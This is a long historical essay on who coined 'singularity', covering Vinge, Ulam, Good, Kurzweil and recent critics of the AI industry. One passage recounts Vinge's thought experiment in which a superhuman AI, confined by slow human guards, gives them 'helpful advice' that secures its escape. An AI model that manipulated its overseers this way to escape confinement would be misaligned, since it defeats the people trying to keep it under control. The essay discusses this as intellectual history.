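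Vinge argued on the panel that people could understand the consequences of earlier inventions once they happened, even if nobody had expected them. In Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, an interview from 2012, he said that Mark Twain would make sense of the twenty-first century within a day or two of arriving, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish. People who built something more intelligent than themselves would be in the goldfish's position. Vinge thought the word "singularity" had probably occurred to him as he was speaking, because an outside observer can get only a few kinds of information out of a black hole (in general relativity, its mass, electric charge and spin). He remembered sharing the panel with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and the science-fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. He thought the term was the only thing he said there that made much difference,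 since the idea of superhuman machines went back at least to the 1950s.

The roboticist Hans Moravec objected to the word "singularity" at once. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), the transcript of a 2008 conversation, Vinge recalls that Moravec, whom he met at the conference, agreed with everything else. Moravec said the change would be smooth and perfectly intelligible to anyone who took part in it, and added, "I intend to ride that curve."

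This is a good objection, because a prediction horizon depends on who is predicting. If people's intelligence grows along with that of their machines, the world may never stop making sense to them, although their grandparents would not understand it. Vinge accepted in 2008 that his claim "may be a moot point" in that case, but he still thought it true of people as they are now.

The word reached print five months after the panel, in Vinge's column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as "impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In physics, a singularity is a place where the equations of general relativity break down. But the centre of a black hole is impenetrable to outsiders mainly because of the event horizon around it, and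 Vinge's image combines the two. The essential singularity of complex analysis has no such horizon, and anyone with the formula for e^(1/z) can calculate its value as close to zero as they like.

In the passage, Vinge makes one of the three claims now associated with the name, the prediction horizon, and gives superhuman intelligence as its cause. He does not argue there that progress is speeding up or that superhuman minds would design better ones. He then says the singularity "already haunts" science-fiction writers because it rules out any realistic story about an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, he says, a writer needs a nuclear war in between to hold technology back.

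### The fiction of the 1980s

Vinge was writing about the idea long before he had a word for it. "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine *Analog* published in 1966, is about amplifying intelligence by linking a brain to computers, and he told Blaschke that it ends by mentioning how radically things might then change. His novella *True Names* (1981) takes place largely inside a computer network. Minsky, who had sat on the panel with Vinge, wrote an afterword to it that makes nearly the same argument as Good. He warned that the "ultimate risk" would come when people designed programs "to make themselves grow increasingly powerful". Josić, a mathematician at the University of Houston, quotes this warning in a radio essay.

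Vinge's novels that followed are partly ways around the problem he raised in the *Omni* column. *The Peace War* (1984) introduces "bobbles", impenetrable force fields inside which time stops. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people who were inside bobbles at the critical time come out to find the rest of humanity gone and argue about whether it died out or became something else. This let Vinge write a novel about the singularity without describing it. For *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he invented a galaxy with zones, in some of which superhuman intelligence is physically impossible. He called these zones a "tunable restriction on progress".

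Vinge met the horizon as a practical difficulty in writing fiction before he made it a theory. This makes his belief in it easy to understand, but a novelist's difficulty is weak evidence about the future, because a forecaster can often manage with much less detail than a novelist, who has to know what a character would do on a particular afternoon.

### The 1993 paper

Vinge made the full argument on 30 or 31 March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, describes four routes to superhuman intelligence:

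1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
2. A large computer network "wakes up", together with the people who use it.
3. The link between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Vinge called the improvement of human minds with computers "intelligence amplification", and thought it very likely easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a person. He had hoped it would also be safer, but by the end of the paper he was unsure, because an informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

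The first three routes depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his date largely on this trend. The science-fiction writer Charles Platt had reminded him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge therefore gave fixed years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The paper thus has two deadlines, 2030 and the end of the "thirty years" in its abstract, which ran out in March 2023. In Think:Act Magazine's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), he kept to 2030, unless a catastrophe ended civilisation first. He died in March 2024.

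He also explained how the forecast could fail. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of the participants thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while the majority expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about twenty years and a ten-billionfold gap in about sixty-six, around 2058. Vinge thought that if the gap were that large, the singularity might never happen. He expected that hardware would instead stop improving in the early 2000s, because its design would become too complex for people and they would have no smarter machine to help.

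Unlike any of the earlier texts, the paper contains all three of the claims that now go under the name "singularity". It begins with accelerating change, "the central feature of this century". It also describes an intelligence explosion, in which superhuman minds create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", and a prediction horizon, a point "where our models must be discarded". Vinge supports the explosion with an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection allows, but people can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. The analogy shows that one such jump has happened but, like Good's argument, leaves open whether another would lead to a series of jumps.

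Vinge credits Good and quotes his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. He says that Good "captured the essence of the runaway" but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge writes that a machine like the one Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Locking it up would not help, he argues. He asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house by guards who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for ten years in about five minutes of the guards' time, and sooner or later could offer them "helpful advice" that happened to secure an escape. The argument is persuasive if the guards act on what the prisoner tells them, but less so if they ask only questions whose answers they can check, although they would then get much less use out of their prisoner. Vinge expected such cautious developers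 to lose out to competitors. He wrote that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

Von Neumann had given a similar reason for rejecting bans in his 1955 *Fortune* essay. Vinge probably did not get it from him, as the essay is not among the thirty entries in Vinge's bibliography. The only entry about von Neumann is Ulam's memoir.

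### Whether Vinge took the word from Ulam

In 1993 Vinge quoted Ulam's whole sentence and commented that "Von Neumann even uses the term singularity", though he added that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence" of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He did not mention when he had first read the memoir.

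The *Locus* interview comes closest to an answer. Vinge recalled the 1982 panel first, then the *Omni* column, and then NASA's invitation in "'92 or '93", for which he wrote an essay "where I also tried to look at precursors". He mentioned Ulam's obituary immediately after that, so he probably found the sentence about ten years after he began using the word. The "even" in the 1993 paper also suggests that he was pleasantly surprised to find it. But he never explicitly said that he had not known the sentence before, and he gave the interview nearly two decades after the panel.

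Vinge may also have taken the word from his mathematical training. He wrote his doctoral thesis in complex analysis at the University of California, San Diego, under Stefan Warschawski, and published its results in *Solutions to Extremal Problems in Ep Space* (Vinge 1974). The problem is to find the analytic function on a region of the complex plane whose boundary values come closest to given values. He solves one case with an integral equation that has a "weak singularity", meaning that a quantity in it becomes infinite at certain points, but so slowly that the integral stays finite. For example, 1/√x is infinite at x = 0, yet the area under its curve from 0 to 1 is exactly 2. Essential singularities are much more elementary, and students learn about them in a first course on complex analysis.

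With this background, Vinge did not need to learn the word from Ulam. But he was also the kind of reader who might pick up the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, and its memorial issue on von Neumann had been in libraries since he was thirteen. His training makes it easier to believe that he coined the term independently, but also that he had once read the memoir.

The comparison Vinge chose in 1983, a black hole, is better evidence. Somebody borrowing from Ulam might have written of an essential singularity, or at least used an image from mathematics. When Blaschke asked whether his concept owed more to science fiction or to mathematics, Vinge could not say which had influenced him more. His reason for the word hardly changed over the years. He told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview included in Elon University's collection of predictions, that he called the event a singularity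 because things beyond it are "completely unknowable". His reason concerns what can be known, whereas Ulam's sentence is about whether human affairs can continue.

People also forget where they learned things, and the 1993 paper has an example. Vinge discusses Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. In the bibliography, he asks for help finding the source, though he clearly recalls hearing about the rule "sometime in the 1960s". If he could remember one of Good's ideas for some twenty-five years without knowing where it came from, he could have remembered a word of Ulam's in the same way and believed it was his own.

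Vinge therefore probably coined the term independently, but nobody has proved it. A letter or notebook from before August 1982 in which he mentioned Ulam's memoir would be strong evidence against it. Vinge was relaxed about who came first, and told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress come to the idea "for the most part independently".

The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is the *Omni* column, and the editors ask readers for anything older than 1983. Socrates (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, also presents a scan of the column as the term's first use in its modern technological context. An earlier citation would have to date from before January 1983 and use "singularity" as the editors define it, for the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society, especially when machine intelligence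 outpaces human intelligence. Good's paper describes this event without using the word, and the 1960 doomsday article uses the word for a point on a population graph. A programme or recording of the Pittsburgh panel that showed Vinge using the term would move the date back by five months.

Ulam's sentence is harder to rule out. He used the word for a point at which technology transforms human life, which arguably meets the first half of the definition 25 years before Vinge's column. The editors do not list the sentence, although they quote Vinge talking about it. A lexicographer could reasonably object that "some essential singularity" is a passing comparison, whereas Vinge named an event he expected. Vinge's column therefore has the earliest known use of the word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but Ulam had already applied it to technology and history.

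### The quotation in other hands

The word's meaning began to change while Vinge was still the only person known for it. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", which *Analog* published in April 1989, a character explains that the singularity will come when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up "will overwhelm us". This definition keeps accelerating change but drops superhuman intelligence. The character credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as if they were two people.

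By 1998 the concept had serious readers. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Hanson describes an online debate that ended with two weeks of open discussion on the Extropians' email list. His invitees included Minsky, Moravec and Good, who had published his paper on ultraintelligent machines in 1965.

Ulam's sentence spread with the concept, mostly through the 1993 paper, and the way Vinge presented it made later mistakes easy. He copied the words accurately, apart from a hyphen in "ever-accelerating" that appears in the *Whole Earth Review* reprint, *Technological Singularity*. But he introduced them as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann and set the sentence as a block quotation. Without its first four words, "One conversation centered on", the sentence looks like a statement by von Neumann.

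Vinge's summaries moved further from Ulam's text over time. In 1993 he described von Neumann as thinking about normal progress. By 2001 he was saying that von Neumann had predicted progress so advanced that the situation would be "unknowable", and in 2008 he spoke of von Neumann's vision of progress "going so fast that people can't understand it". Ulam's sentence does not mention knowing or understanding. Vinge seems to have read his own prediction horizon into it, perhaps because "singularity" had meant that to him for so long.

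Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the quotation to a far larger audience. Kurzweil writes that in the 1950s von Neumann "was quoted as saying" that the accelerating progress of technology gives the appearance of approaching a singularity. He starts the quotation after Ulam's opening words, so readers don't see that Ulam was describing a conversation, and he replaces "changes in the mode of human life" with an ellipsis. The shortened quotation is about technology alone and appears to be in von Neumann's own words. Kurzweil marks this last cut honestly, but it removes the half of the remark most closely connected with von Neumann's worries about politics and society.

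Kurzweil then credits von Neumann with two important observations, acceleration and singularity, and explains the first as the idea that human progress is exponential. Ulam wrote only that progress was "ever accelerating", which is true of many curves. An exponential also fits the word "singularity" poorly, because it never becomes infinite at a finite time. Kurzweil believes that in some industries the rate of exponential growth itself rises, because success attracts more investment, but even a curve whose exponent grows exponentially stays finite at any finite time. He concedes that his singularity isn't literally infinite and says it only looks that way from a limited perspective.

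Kurzweil chose 2045 as the year in which, by his projections, the new machine intelligence created will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. A threshold of a million times would have put the date about ten doublings earlier. Vinge was instead estimating when somebody would first create a mind better than a human one, however powerful machines became after that. Kurzweil also gives little weight to a prediction horizon, since he describes what follows the singularity, including the spread of intelligence through the whole universe.

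Writers of reference works have changed the quotation further. One online encyclopedia entry, *Technological Singularity*, correctly credits the report to Ulam in 1958 but omits "ever" and "the mode of" from the quotation without an ellipsis. The loss is small, though without "the mode of" it is less clear that the changes are in how people live. Another version of the same entry omits only "ever", so editors may have dropped the two phrases at different times.

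The library supplier EBSCO's reference article, also called *Technological Singularity*, states that von Neumann used the term in 1958, the same posthumous date as in the *Forbes* article. That is the year Ulam's memoir was published, and a writer who leaves out Ulam has no other date for von Neumann's remark. Orban made the opposite mistake in his interview with Vinge, where he placed the idea in the 1940s. The conversation may have taken place then, but nobody knows. He also called the singularity "a concept from space", and the EBSCO article likewise traces the term to astrophysics. Mathematicians were writing about essential singularities in the nineteenth century, well before anyone had a theory of black holes.

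Some sources also misdate Vinge's use of the term. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* puts the *Omni* column in January 1993, ten years late and two months before the NASA symposium. Think:Act Magazine's editors wrote that he coined the term in 1993, and the EBSCO article puts his application of it to computers in the same year. Anyone who relied on these works would conclude that von Neumann named the singularity in 1958 and that Vinge applied the name to AI thirty-five years later.

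### The word in 2025 and 2026

Heads of AI companies now use the word about the present. In June 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI published "The Gentle Singularity", which opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Vinge used the same image from physics for a point beyond which the future can't be predicted, but Altman goes on to make predictions. He forecasts that systems capable of novel insights will probably arrive in 2026 and that robots able to do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027.

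Altman mainly means accelerating change. He describes progress as "one smooth curve", an exponential that looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back. Moravec told Vinge almost the same thing in Pittsburgh, but thought it a reason to avoid the word. Altman also makes a modest version of the intelligence explosion claim. Researchers already use AI to speed up their work on AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he grants that this differs from a system that rewrites its own code without help.

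Others have used the word without making an argument. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote in a January 2026 post that "We have entered the Singularity", but did not make clear which of the three claims he was making. Magnus (2026), in *What the Singularity Actually Means*, a blog post from the end of July, complains that people treat the word as a synonym for artificial general intelligence, for superintelligence, or for "the day AI gets really good". This looser usage refers to a level of ability. Vinge's definition also began with one, but he chose the name for what he thought would follow, a world that people could not understand.

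Altman announced the singularity's arrival in the same month. The evidence needed to support such an announcement depends on what "singularity" means. If it means accelerating change, the claim cannot be checked, because no point on an exponential curve is special. If it means an intelligence explosion, researchers could try to measure whether each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement. If it means a prediction horizon, forecasts would fail, including those of well-informed people such as Altman.

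## Critics who trace the singularity to Vinge and to California

Critics of the AI industry often answer such announcements with a history of the word that usually starts with Vinge. Tracing the singularity to him can mean crediting him with coining the word, forming the idea, or founding the movement of people who expect it. Vinge's 1983 column is the strongest candidate for the first use of the word in its present sense, but Good had published the main argument about machines eighteen years earlier. Neither fact shows who built the movement, which is what most of the critics care about.

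### Farrell and the two sides of the AI dispute

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, gives Vinge a larger role than most. His essay for *The Economist*, *AI's Big Rift is Like a Religious Schism* (Farrell, 2023), begins with Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who proposed a religion of scientific progress with Isaac Newton as its chief saint. The economist Friedrich Hayek later described with some glee how this religion split into feuding sects. Farrell's present-day sects are the "doomers", who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and the effective accelerationists, who want people to develop it as fast as possible.

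He returned to the dispute in *Vico's Singularity*, published in his newsletter Programmable Mutter a few weeks after Vinge died in 2024. The essay traces both sides to Vinge's 1993 paper for NASA. It describes them as having taken different branches of "Vinge's Fork", with one side expecting uncontrollable AI to crush civilisation and the other expecting humanity to flourish and spread through the cosmos with AI's help.

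The 1993 paper includes both possibilities, describing machines that nobody can lock up and people whose computers make them superhumanly intelligent. But showing that today's factions got their views from the paper requires evidence of who read it and what they took from it. Some evidence exists for the doomers. The Extropians spent two weeks in 1998 debating Vinge's version of the singularity, and Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, had been an Extropian and in 2007 credited Vinge with the word.

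Yudkowsky's followers did not keep all of Vinge's idea. Farrell writes that they treat superhuman machines as reasoning beings with comprehensible goals, so game theory might constrain them. Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he thought people could not understand what such minds would do. In this respect the doomers are closer to Good, who expected an intelligence explosion and worried about whether the first machine would be docile. Farrell mentions in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, also from Programmable Mutter, that Vinge quoted Good.

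Farrell traces the accelerationists mostly to people other than Vinge. He derives their movement from Nick Land, a British philosopher who wrote of a "technocapital singularity" and saw the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence. The investor Marc Andreessen then turned Land's vision into a blander "techno-optimism" for the general public. Farrell doesn't say that Land got the word from Vinge, but he does point to a forerunner of Land's ideas, a 1975 essay in the magazine *Galaxy* by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle about a Stephen Hawking lecture on black holes. Pournelle came away believing that anything might emerge from a singularity and that the universe might not be knowable by reason. As they drove away from Pasadena, his companion Larry Niven said he could imagine people praying to a singularity.

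Pournelle's essay came eight years before Vinge's column in *Omni* and, like the column, combines a black hole with a limit to human understanding. But the essay is about physics and does not predict that technology will produce a singularity. Vinge may have read it, since he was publishing science fiction at the time, but Farrell does not suggest that he did. The essay shows at least that the image was available to science-fiction writers in California before Vinge used it.

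Farrell also thinks the fork is much older than Vinge. The eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico held that people can fully understand only what they have made, but Kafka's heroes struggle with systems that people have made and nobody can understand. Farrell thinks the Industrial Revolution forced this choice on everybody, and that the future people now imagine is "only superficially the future that Vinge made". He credits Vinge with the terms of a dispute in Silicon Valley, but not with the anxiety behind it. Von Neumann's 1955 essay, about an industrial revolution that had outgrown the political order around it, would fit easily into this longer history, although Farrell does not mention it there.

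Farrell has put the matter more bluntly in a paper with the statistician Cosma Shalizi. In 2026, Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* quoted the paper as saying that debates about AI "grow out of 1990s science fiction". This describes well where many of the industry's leaders found their ideas, but not where those ideas began. Vinge's column came out in 1983, his 1993 text was a symposium paper, and Good was not writing fiction. Compact's own wording is more careful and credits Vinge with "the version" of the singularity that still haunts people's imaginations.

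### Becker's book and its reviewers

Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, a 2025 book about the futures that technology billionaires want, is one of the longest recent attacks on these ideas. Farrell (2025), who reviewed the book for the website Lawfare in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, writes that it begins with Yudkowsky and his hopes for perfect health and immortality. Becker calls the general outlook the "ideology of technological salvation", the belief that if we align the AI and avoid the apocalypse, technology will deal with everything else.

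Farrell's review describes Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as the gurus who created a loosely shared vision of AI long before ChatGPT. Farrell writes that Vinge developed it in the 1990s and the other two in the 2000s, all from "still earlier ideas". For these, he refers to Becker's discussion of Isaac Asimov and other writers from the "Golden Age" of science fiction, between the 1930s and the 1960s. Farrell's account of the book includes no earlier modern figures and does not mention von Neumann, Ulam or Good.

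Fiction is part of this history. At least one writer had already imagined the first step of an intelligence explosion in a story that Good discussed in 1965, about a machine that fears for its job. But Farrell attributes the full argument to Vinge, describing it as a feedback loop in which AI systems repeatedly make themselves smarter and transform the human condition in an afternoon. The speed does come from Vinge, who wrote that the change might take "the blink of an eye", but he acknowledged that the loop was Good's idea.

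The review is more reliable about the movement. Becker and Farrell place the culture behind it in the San Francisco Bay Area, where longtermists, Rationalists and believers in the singularity argued with one another online and in person. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, Soft Machines' review of Becker's book, the reviewer recalls being invited to speak about nanotechnology at a "Foresight Vision Weekend" in San Francisco in 2005. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started a yearly Singularity Summit in 2006 under the auspices of Yudkowsky's institute.

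Farrell adds that the founders of OpenAI believed the singularity was near and persuaded rich people in Silicon Valley that they had to act. He also reports, from off-the-record conversations, that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something loosely resembling Vinge's singularity. He says this was the main reason the United States denied China the most advanced chips. Readers cannot check such conversations, and an official could have picked up the idea from an AI company without hearing of Vinge. If Farrell is right, though, Vinge's influence reached well beyond California.

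Reviewers have disagreed about the book, but seldom about its history. Soft Machines calls it "quite fair to the protagonists". A reply on dw2blog agrees with Becker that some technology leaders are self-righteous and disregard their critics, but says he sets up strawmen of the real concerns about superintelligence. Horgan, in *The Singularity Cult*, praises Becker and says that singularitarians are too smart to worship God and so worship technology. This psychological explanation might account for why some people find the singularity attractive, but it could hardly explain why the word occurred to a mathematician in the 1950s or earlier.

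### Gebru and Torres's line through eugenics

"The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres in the journal *First Monday*, places less emphasis on California. Gebru and Torres ask why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, and they begin their answer with Francis Galton in Victorian England. According to Anuja Jaiswal's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they divide eugenics into two waves. In the first, which started with Galton and declined in the 1970s, eugenicists encouraged people with traits they valued to have more children and tried to stop those they called unfit from having any. The second wave came in the 1990s, when advances in biotechnology made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation.

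Transhumanism connects the two waves. Julian Huxley, the British biologist who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The transhumanists Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988. Yudkowsky was active among the Extropians before he founded the Singularity Institute. On this basis, Gebru and Torres say that the seven movements in their acronym "have a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics". They also argue that the movements share members, visions of paradise and doom, discriminatory attitudes, and rich supporters.

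According to a digest by the educational group Globaia, the paper's leading figures for singularitarianism are Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. The digest dates the word "singularitarianism" to 1991 and gives 2005, when Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out, as the other important year. Neither Jaiswal nor Globaia mentions von Neumann, Ulam, Good or Vinge. Digests leave out most of a paper's references, so this alone is weak evidence about the paper. But Torres's long 2023 Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, covers much of the same ground and doesn't mention any of the four men either.

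In the essay, Torres defines the singularity as the moment when technological development outpaces our comprehension, "perhaps driven by" an intelligence explosion. This definition combines accelerating change, a prediction horizon and Good's argument, and Torres quotes Good's phrase without naming him. Torres also says singularitarians expect the singularity to help bring about a utopia of abundance. The essay is about what people believe now and what they do with their money, so Torres has no particular need to say who thought of each part first.

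Gebru and Torres therefore make a claim about the movement and say little about the word or the idea. Some of the claim is well supported. Huxley was a leading eugenicist, Yudkowsky came out of the Extropian circle, and many of the same people and donors appear in several of the seven groups. The date of 1991 also helps their case, since it means people were talking about singularitarians two years before Vinge's NASA paper, when the Extropy Institute was only three years old.

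The link between eugenics and the singularity itself is weaker. Torres says that Extropianism, singularitarianism and Cosmism are "just variations of transhumanism", which fits Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with machines. It fits Good less well, because his ultraintelligent machine leaves human beings as they are and his paper came out more than twenty years before the Extropy Institute existed. To support the connection, Globaia's digest cites a 2002 essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children, among the risks to humanity's future. The essay is evidence of a prominent transhumanist's attitudes, but not of where the theory of the intelligence explosion came from.

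The digest also says that Huxley developed transhumanism while he was president of the Eugenics Society, but he took that office two years after the essay that made the word popular. This error does little harm to the argument, because he could have been a eugenicist before he became president. *Cosmos-politanism*, a history of transhumanist political thought that begins between the two world wars, complicates the argument more. It includes both Marxists who wanted a world state and free-market anarchists who wanted no state. People with such different politics may all have been interested in improving the human species, but eugenics would then be only one part of what they wanted.

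Silicon Valley enters Gebru and Torres's account late, as the place where the movement gained money and power. Torres's later reference article dates the movement to the early 1990s and says it has been enormously influential in Silicon Valley since about 2015. The 2023 essay dates the start of the bundle slightly earlier, to the late 1980s. With either date, Gebru and Torres trace the movement's ancestry to Britain and America and locate it in California only today, so it would be unfair to accuse them of thinking that the singularity began there.

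### Brennan's objection to the label

Ozy Brennan objects to putting the seven groups together, but accepts that the acronym is sometimes useful. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks it immoral to delay it, but they agree that AI will shape the future and that human minds are not unique. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, who seem to disagree about everything, though a medieval peasant learning about American politics would notice that both parties believe in elections.

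Brennan thinks it is a mistake to infer shared beliefs from shared premises in a conversation. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the galaxy, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these movements. Brennan also defines singularitarianism much more modestly than Torres, as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. Torres includes the expectation of utopia in the definition, so someone who expects such an intelligence and dreads it would be a singularitarian only by Brennan's definition.

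If Brennan is right, the eugenic ancestry of one group does not automatically apply to the others. A person who joined effective altruism to buy mosquito nets, and later began to worry about AI after reading Good, has no obvious connection with Huxley. To show one, a critic would have to trace what that person read and whom they learned from. Brennan also rejects the idea that atheists invented a new religion in the late twentieth century to give their lives meaning. Atheists had tried to find meaning by improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and Brennan sees nothing sinister in that.

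Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* similarly objects that each of the seven names covers a wide variety of views, and that hearing one person defend an idea does not tell you what everyone else under the same label thinks. Its author knows people in Silicon Valley who build new technologies, and says that abstract arguments about the far future don't guide their daily decisions.

Neither Gebru nor Torres seems to have answered Brennan directly, but Torres's Truthdig essay, which Brennan quotes, contains the beginnings of an answer. Torres calls the bundle "a conurbation of movements", like towns that have grown together and no longer have clear borders, and concedes that not everyone in it holds the most radical views. But Torres says the most influential members often do, and thinks the bundle is dangerous because of their influence. Globaia likewise notes that the paper's claim is about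 the ideologies behind the race to build general AI, and that many people working on AI don't realize how close they are to those ideologies.

This is a reasonable defence of studying the groups together, and their memberships do overlap. It does not fully answer Brennan's objection, partly because Torres uses the label in two ways. Early in the essay, a "TESCREAList" is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later it is anyone with links to more than one of the seven. A donor to an effective altruist charity who also reads LessWrong fits the second definition and may not fit the first. Such links are easy to find, but they do not show that the donor believes in the singularity, let alone that the belief came from transhumanists.

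### Critics who credit von Neumann

Other sceptics do begin with von Neumann. The most careful is the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who traces the idea to "a number of different thinkers" in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He starts with Ulam's sentence, which he quotes from its opening words and attributes to Ulam. He then turns to Good, and says only that many people credit Vinge. Walsh's first quibble with the name is that many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. This criticism does not apply to Ulam, because he never said what sort of curve he had in mind.

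Walsh describes Good's prediction as "more specific", as if Good had filled in the details of what Ulam reported. Good was making a different claim, and although he wrote after Ulam, nothing suggests that he had the memoir in mind. A history that lists Ulam, Good and Vinge in order can be correct in every entry and still give readers the impression that a single idea passed from each man to the next.

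The timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* quotes Ulam's sentence under 1958 and says that "in this way von Neumann introduced the concept of singularity". Under 1993, it says that Vinge built on von Neumann and Good. Vinge did build on Good, but he probably found Ulam's sentence only after he had begun using the word "singularity". *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a survey of the debate, leaves out Ulam and says that von Neumann forecast an "essential singularity", in a statement "taken to coin the term" in its current use. The current use involves superhuman machines, which Ulam's sentence does not mention.

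In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, attributes even more to von Neumann. He attacks speculation about AI as shaped by science fiction, religion and business interests. He traces the concept of runaway AI to von Neumann, who he says "had considered but ultimately rejected it" in the mid-1940s, and then follows it through Good to Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge. His sources for this are two recent books about AI by Murray Shanahan and Erik Larson. His account of von Neumann is hard to reconcile with von Neumann's 1949 lectures, which come closest to the idea and do not reject it.

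Admirers of Vinge make similar mistakes. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* says that Vinge coined the term but was not the first to imagine thinking machines building better versions of themselves: "that honor, somewhat predictably, goes to von Neumann". The surviving texts suggest that von Neumann has a claim, through Ulam, to an early use of the word, but that the argument about thinking machines belongs to Good. Von Neumann's fame probably encourages such errors, because people readily believe that he thought of an idea first.

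Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) criticises the singularity without beginning with von Neumann or Vinge. It quotes Turing's warning that people should expect the machines to take control, then turns to Good's paper fourteen years later and Kurzweil in the 1990s. Turing's warning is a better starting point for the idea of machines that surpass people than Ulam's memoir or Vinge's column, and it places the beginning of the story in England.

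### A history that begins with Henry Adams

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by Mark Fisher and John Severini of Georgetown University, is the most useful recent history for sorting out these claims. Fisher and Severini write that von Neumann was the first person to theorise the singularity "in Singularitarian lore", and cite Ulam for the conversation. The word "lore" is apt because Singularitarians adopted von Neumann as a forerunner after Vinge and Kurzweil had quoted the sentence, which doesn't show that they learned much from him.

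Fisher and Severini date the movement to the 1980s and 1990s, and call Vinge's 1983 column the first published statement that a technological singularity was inevitable. In the column, Vinge wrote that the process leading to the singularity "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important". He described the process ten years later in his NASA paper, where Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms: accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion, and competition to build superintelligent machines first. They regard competition as a new element in Vinge's argument, though von Neumann had made a similar point in 1955.

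Fisher and Severini trace the idea of accelerating change to the American historian Henry Adams, half a century before Ulam's memoir. In 1904 Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration", based on how quickly coal output was doubling. He later extended the law to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output that doubles at regular intervals grows only exponentially, so it cannot give such a date. Still, Adams predicted a break in history and gave it a cause and a deadline. That deadline is a year before von Foerster's doomsday, and Adams published it when von Neumann was five and Ulam was a baby.

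In Fisher and Severini's account of these predictions, Adams did not use the word "singularity" or expect machines to design other machines. Fisher and Severini do not claim that von Neumann or Vinge had read him. They also mention the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn's finding that singularitarian ideas resemble those of the French Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and may have a direct historical link to them. Such a link would mean that part of what critics call a Californian faith came from Teilhard.

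## Whether the earlier origin weakens the critics' case

Von Neumann and Ulam fit poorly into an account of the singularity as a Californian faith. They had their conversation at least thirty years before the Extropy Institute existed. Both were serious mathematicians who knew the newest technology firsthand, and neither had investors to impress. If people like that could see accelerating technology as heading for a break in history, we don't need hippies or venture capital to explain the idea. Critics who call the singularity a product of Californian culture may have assumed that it began in California because many people there believe in it.

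The strength of this objection depends on whether a critic thinks California supplied the word, the idea, the movement of people who expect a singularity, or the reason technology firms now like the idea. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a critic can be wrong about the word but right about the movement.

### The word and the idea

Ulam's 1958 sentence connected "singularity" with technology and human history twenty-five years before Vinge's column, which contradicts the claim that California supplied the word. Critics can still make the narrower claim that California supplied the word for the arrival of superhuman machines. Vinge did live in San Diego, but by his own account he first used the term in Pittsburgh, so his residence is weak evidence that the word is Californian.

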